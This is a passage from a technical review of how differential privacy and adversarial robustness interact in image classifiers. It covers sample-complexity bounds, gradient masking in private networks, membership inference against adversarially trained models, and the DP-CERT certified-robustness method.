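in every perpendicular direction. A larger radius increases it. Clipping does too, according to Hayes and colleagues, because it keeps the weights short. With r = 0.1 and weights of length 5, the curvature is 0.01, and halving the length of the weights doubles it.

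To test this, they trained 2,500 classifiers on MNIST with various radii and clipping lengths, and another 2,500 with various radii and privacy budgets. Small radii combined with weak clipping or loose budgets gave the lowest curvature, and classifiers with low curvature were more accurate. But the formula gives zero curvature when r = 0, however strong the clipping, so it can't explain why private training alone lowers accuracy. The formula also implies that privacy noise should reduce curvature, because the noise makes the weights longer on average. Curvature and accuracy changed together in the experiments, but a tighter constraint could cause both changes.

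### Why linear classifiers need more examples under both constraints

For linear classification, Ghazi and colleagues calculated how many more examples are needed to meet both constraints. The inputs have length at most 1, some linear classifier separates the classes with margin γ, and the learner must withstand ℓ2 attacks of radius 0.9γ. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors, and applies to a fixed ε and at least 1/γ² dimensions.

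| Requirement | Examples | With γ = 0.1 and d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness only | 1/γ² | 100 |
| Privacy only | 1/γ² | 100 |
| Both, δ > 0 | √d/γ | 1,000 |
| Both, δ = 0 | d | 10,000 |

The third row's lower bound applies only to learners that must output a linear classifier, whereas the fourth row's applies to every learner.

The proof for δ = 0 shows why the requirements compound. In d dimensions, one can choose exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions. Each direction defines a dataset with positive examples slightly more than γ from the origin along that direction and negative examples at the opposite point. The positive point of one dataset is less than 1.8γ from the negative point of any other, so an attacker could move both to the same place. No classifier can therefore be robust on two of these datasets, so their sets of acceptable classifiers do not overlap.

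Privacy makes it hard for a learner to single out the right set. Replacing all n records changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor exponential in εn. The learner must therefore give each of the exponentially many sets some minimum probability, whichever dataset it has. Those probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so n must be at least on the order of d/ε. Without an attacker, one linear classifier is right on about half of the datasets, so the learner has far fewer alternatives to distinguish.

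This theorem fits the view that both losses come from too little data. In Ghazi and colleagues' setting, a perfectly robust classifier exists, and a private learner finds a nearly perfect one with enough examples. The theorem also means that a joint loss larger than the sum of the separate losses doesn't rule out a common cause. Such a loss counts against the narrower idea that both methods lose accuracy on the same images, because the two losses would then overlap.

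### Whether private networks resist attacks

Differential privacy does not by itself make a network robust. *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets, 2020) compared an ordinary network with a private one on MNIST, with ε below 5. On clean images, the ordinary network scored 99.1% and the private one 96.5%. Under a 40-step PGD attack at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, they scored 80.4% and 60.9%, so the gap grew from under 3 points to nearly 20. Test images were on average about 15% closer to the decision boundary in the private network. Non-adversarial changes also reduced its accuracy more. On digits with altered brightness, the private network scored 28% and the ordinary one 97%.

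Xu and Chen attribute this fragility to patterns unrelated to the class that the network picks up from the privacy noise.

Some private networks seem robust only because PGD fails on them. Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, trained two small architectures on MNIST with various noise multipliers and clipping lengths. In one architecture with σ = 2 and C = 10, more PGD steps stopped helping the attacker before every image had been fooled. An attack that uses no gradients, with an ℓ2 limit of 1, then succeeded on 98.3% of images, compared with 19.1% for the ordinary network. Most of the private network's gradients were zero and some of the others were huge, which left PGD with little useful information. (*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) cites a rise from 19% to 95% in this study as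 an increase in membership inference, but those figures are success rates of the gradient-free attack.)

The same experiments show that ε does not determine robustness. Boenisch and colleagues measured how large an ℓ2 change an optimization-based attack needed to fool a network on every image. For the ordinary networks, the change needed was about 1.2 in both architectures. With σ = 1.3, raising C from 1 to 10 lowered it from 1.37 to 0.45 in one architecture and from 1.06 to 0.83 in the other. All four private networks have the same privacy guarantee because they share the same σ, but one was more robust than its ordinary counterpart and three were less robust.

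Bu and Zhang found an even stronger effect of tuning. At ε = 2, lowering the learning rate of their pretrained classifier from 1/2 to 1/64 reduced clean accuracy from 92.7% to 89.5% but raised robust accuracy at 2/255 from 27.0% to 81.0%. At 4/255, a private classifier tuned for robustness reached 68.9% robust accuracy, compared with 53.6% for a non-private one tuned the same way. All six attacks in their comparison use gradients, so a test with a gradient-free attack would also be useful, given the results of Boenisch and colleagues.

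Bu and Zhang give a theoretical reason why clipping could improve robustness. They consider two Gaussian classes, one more spread out than the other, and a linear classifier that learns only where to place its boundary. In ordinary training, the spread-out class produces longer gradients, which push the boundary away from that class. Clipping makes all gradients about equally long, so the boundary can move back towards the spread-out class. The most robust boundary lies in the same direction, so clipping can lower clean accuracy and raise robustness together.

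This is the clearest case in which the two losses share a cause, but it is narrow. It depends on unequal spread, and it comes from clipping rather than from the noise that privacy also requires. Bu and Zhang also prove that such a private classifier is the most robust linear classifier at some radius. This result is weaker than it seems, because every boundary on that side of the ordinary one is optimal at some radius.

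The benefit also did not carry over to fully trained networks. Bu and Zhang privately trained all the weights of a pretrained ResNet-18 to recognize smiles in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity face photographs. At ε = 2, its robust accuracy at a radius of 2/255 was 1.3%, compared with 1.2% for the ordinary network. They had not searched carefully for robust settings, but no such search would be needed if the privacy guarantee itself provided robustness.

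### Whether robust networks protect their training data

A membership inference attack tries to tell whether a particular record was in the training set. *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Shokri and Mittal, 2019) tested an attack based on a network's confidence in an image's correct label. With equal numbers of training and test images, guessing is right 50% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the attack was right 57.4% of the time for an ordinary Wide-ResNet and 75.7% for an adversarially trained one. The second figure exceeds the 73% limit that differential privacy with ε = 1 and δ = 0 would place on any attacker. All six defences tested, including three with provable robustness, leaked more than ordinary training.

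Most of the leak comes from the robustness itself. The adversarially trained network withstood PGD on 96.1% of its training images but only 46.6% of test images. Someone could therefore run PGD on an image and guess that it was in the training set if the network still classified it correctly. By those figures, the guess would be right about 75% of the time, without using confidence scores. The same test on unaltered images would be right about 56% of the time.

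He, Fu and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness, Privacy, and Generalization of Adversarial Training*, connect the leak to gradient length. They divide the largest gradient length in adversarial training by the largest in ordinary training, and usually find a ratio above 1. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, membership inference was more successful when the ratio was higher. They also derive a privacy guarantee that weakens as the ratio rises. However, they do so by treating the randomness of ordinary SGD batches as Laplace noise, so the result is not comparable to DP-SGD's guarantee.

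Adversarial training can also reduce the leak. *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning* (Hayes, 2020) measures the leak as test loss minus training loss, using the Gaussian data from *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, in which each coordinate has mean μ or −μ and standard deviation s. If r = μ/2 and s = 100μ, the robust classifier overfits more than the ordinary one once there are about 11,000 examples, but less when there are far fewer. If r = 2μ, it overfits less for any number of examples. Hayes uses the formula with the reversed sign noted earlier, but correcting it only halves the differences.

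Experiments with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 showed the same pattern at a radius of 8/255. With between 200 and 500 training images, the robust network resisted membership inference better than the ordinary one. Both networks leaked less as the training set grew, but leakage fell faster in the ordinary network, and with the full dataset the robust network leaked more.

A similar conflict appears in defences other than DP-SGD. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* compares three general-purpose privacy defences and finds that the ones that leaked less also had lower robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Every network had 0% robust accuracy at a perturbation radius of about 8/255, so the comparison relies on smaller radii.

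These results suggest that the two methods don't limit the same thing. DP-SGD limits each training image's influence on the network, whereas adversarial training can increase that influence by making the network give the same answer throughout a region around the image. If both methods limited the same quantity, tightening either constraint should strengthen both protections, but on full-sized datasets adversarial training usually weakens privacy. A shortage of data could still contribute to both accuracy losses, because a robust network leaks the most information about its training images when its robustness doesn't carry over to new ones.

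### Methods that provide both guarantees

Combining the methods requires care because an altered copy of an image reveals information about the original. DP-CERT, the method introduced in *Augment then Smooth* (Wu, Ashari Ghomi and colleagues, 2023), averages the gradients of all copies of an image before clipping, as De and colleagues did with crops and flips. This works for both random and adversarial alterations.

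DP-CERT then uses randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. This gives a certified radius, within which no attack can change the answer, except for a small chance of error in the sampling. If the noise has standard deviation s, and the two most common answers have probabilities p₁ and p₂, the certified ℓ2 radius is

(s/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

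With s = 0.25, p₁ = 90% and p₂ = 10%, the radius is about 0.32. Smoothing happens after training, so it uses none of the privacy budget.

The next table shows results at ε = 3 and s = 0.25 for the version that trains on copies with Gaussian noise. The first number in each cell is clean accuracy without smoothing. The second is certified accuracy, the share of test images that the smoothed network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.25.

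| Dataset | Ordinary training | DP-SGD | DP-CERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1%; 83.6% | 98.1%; 88.3% | 98.1%; 95.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.3%; 55.5% | 85.9%; 53.2% | 84.8%; 75.8% |
| CIFAR-10, pretrained | 94.8%; 9.5% | 89.7%; 3.3% | 87.6%; 41.8% |

Adding noisy copies of the training examples to private training greatly improved certified accuracy. It did not lower clean accuracy on MNIST, but lowered it by 1.1 points on Fashion-MNIST and 2.1 points on CIFAR-10. Private training alone improved certified accuracy on MNIST and lowered it on the other two datasets. Adversarial copies worked about as well as random ones, so Wu and colleagues recommend random copies, which take less compute. But they report no network trained for robustness without privacy, so we can't compare the joint loss with the sum of the separate losses.

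*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) uses the mathematics of privacy accounting to certify robustness against an attacker who both adds or removes a limited number of training records and changes the test input within an ℓ2 limit. Each threat still needs its own source of noise. The noise in DP-SGD protects against the changed records, and Gaussian noise at test time protects against the changed input.

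### The missing experiment

The four-way comparison by Hayes and colleagues has the right design but covers only one small network, one easy dataset, one privacy budget and one radius. Nobody seems to have repeated it across a range of each. Testing three budgets and three radii on one architecture and dataset would require training 16 networks: one ordinary, three private, three adversarially trained and nine trained under both constraints. Doing this for three network sizes on each of three datasets would bring the total to 144, not counting repeat runs to measure random variation.

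Researchers would have to tune every network for the same goal, since Bu and Zhang's results change direction with the tuning. For example, they could choose the settings that give each network the highest clean accuracy, while requiring the two adversarially trained groups to reach a fixed robust accuracy. They should also repeat some of the runs on subsets of each dataset. If a shortage of data makes the losses compound, the joint loss should exceed the sum of the separate losses by less as the training set grows. Recording which test images each network misclassifies would show whether the private and robust networks fail on the same ones.
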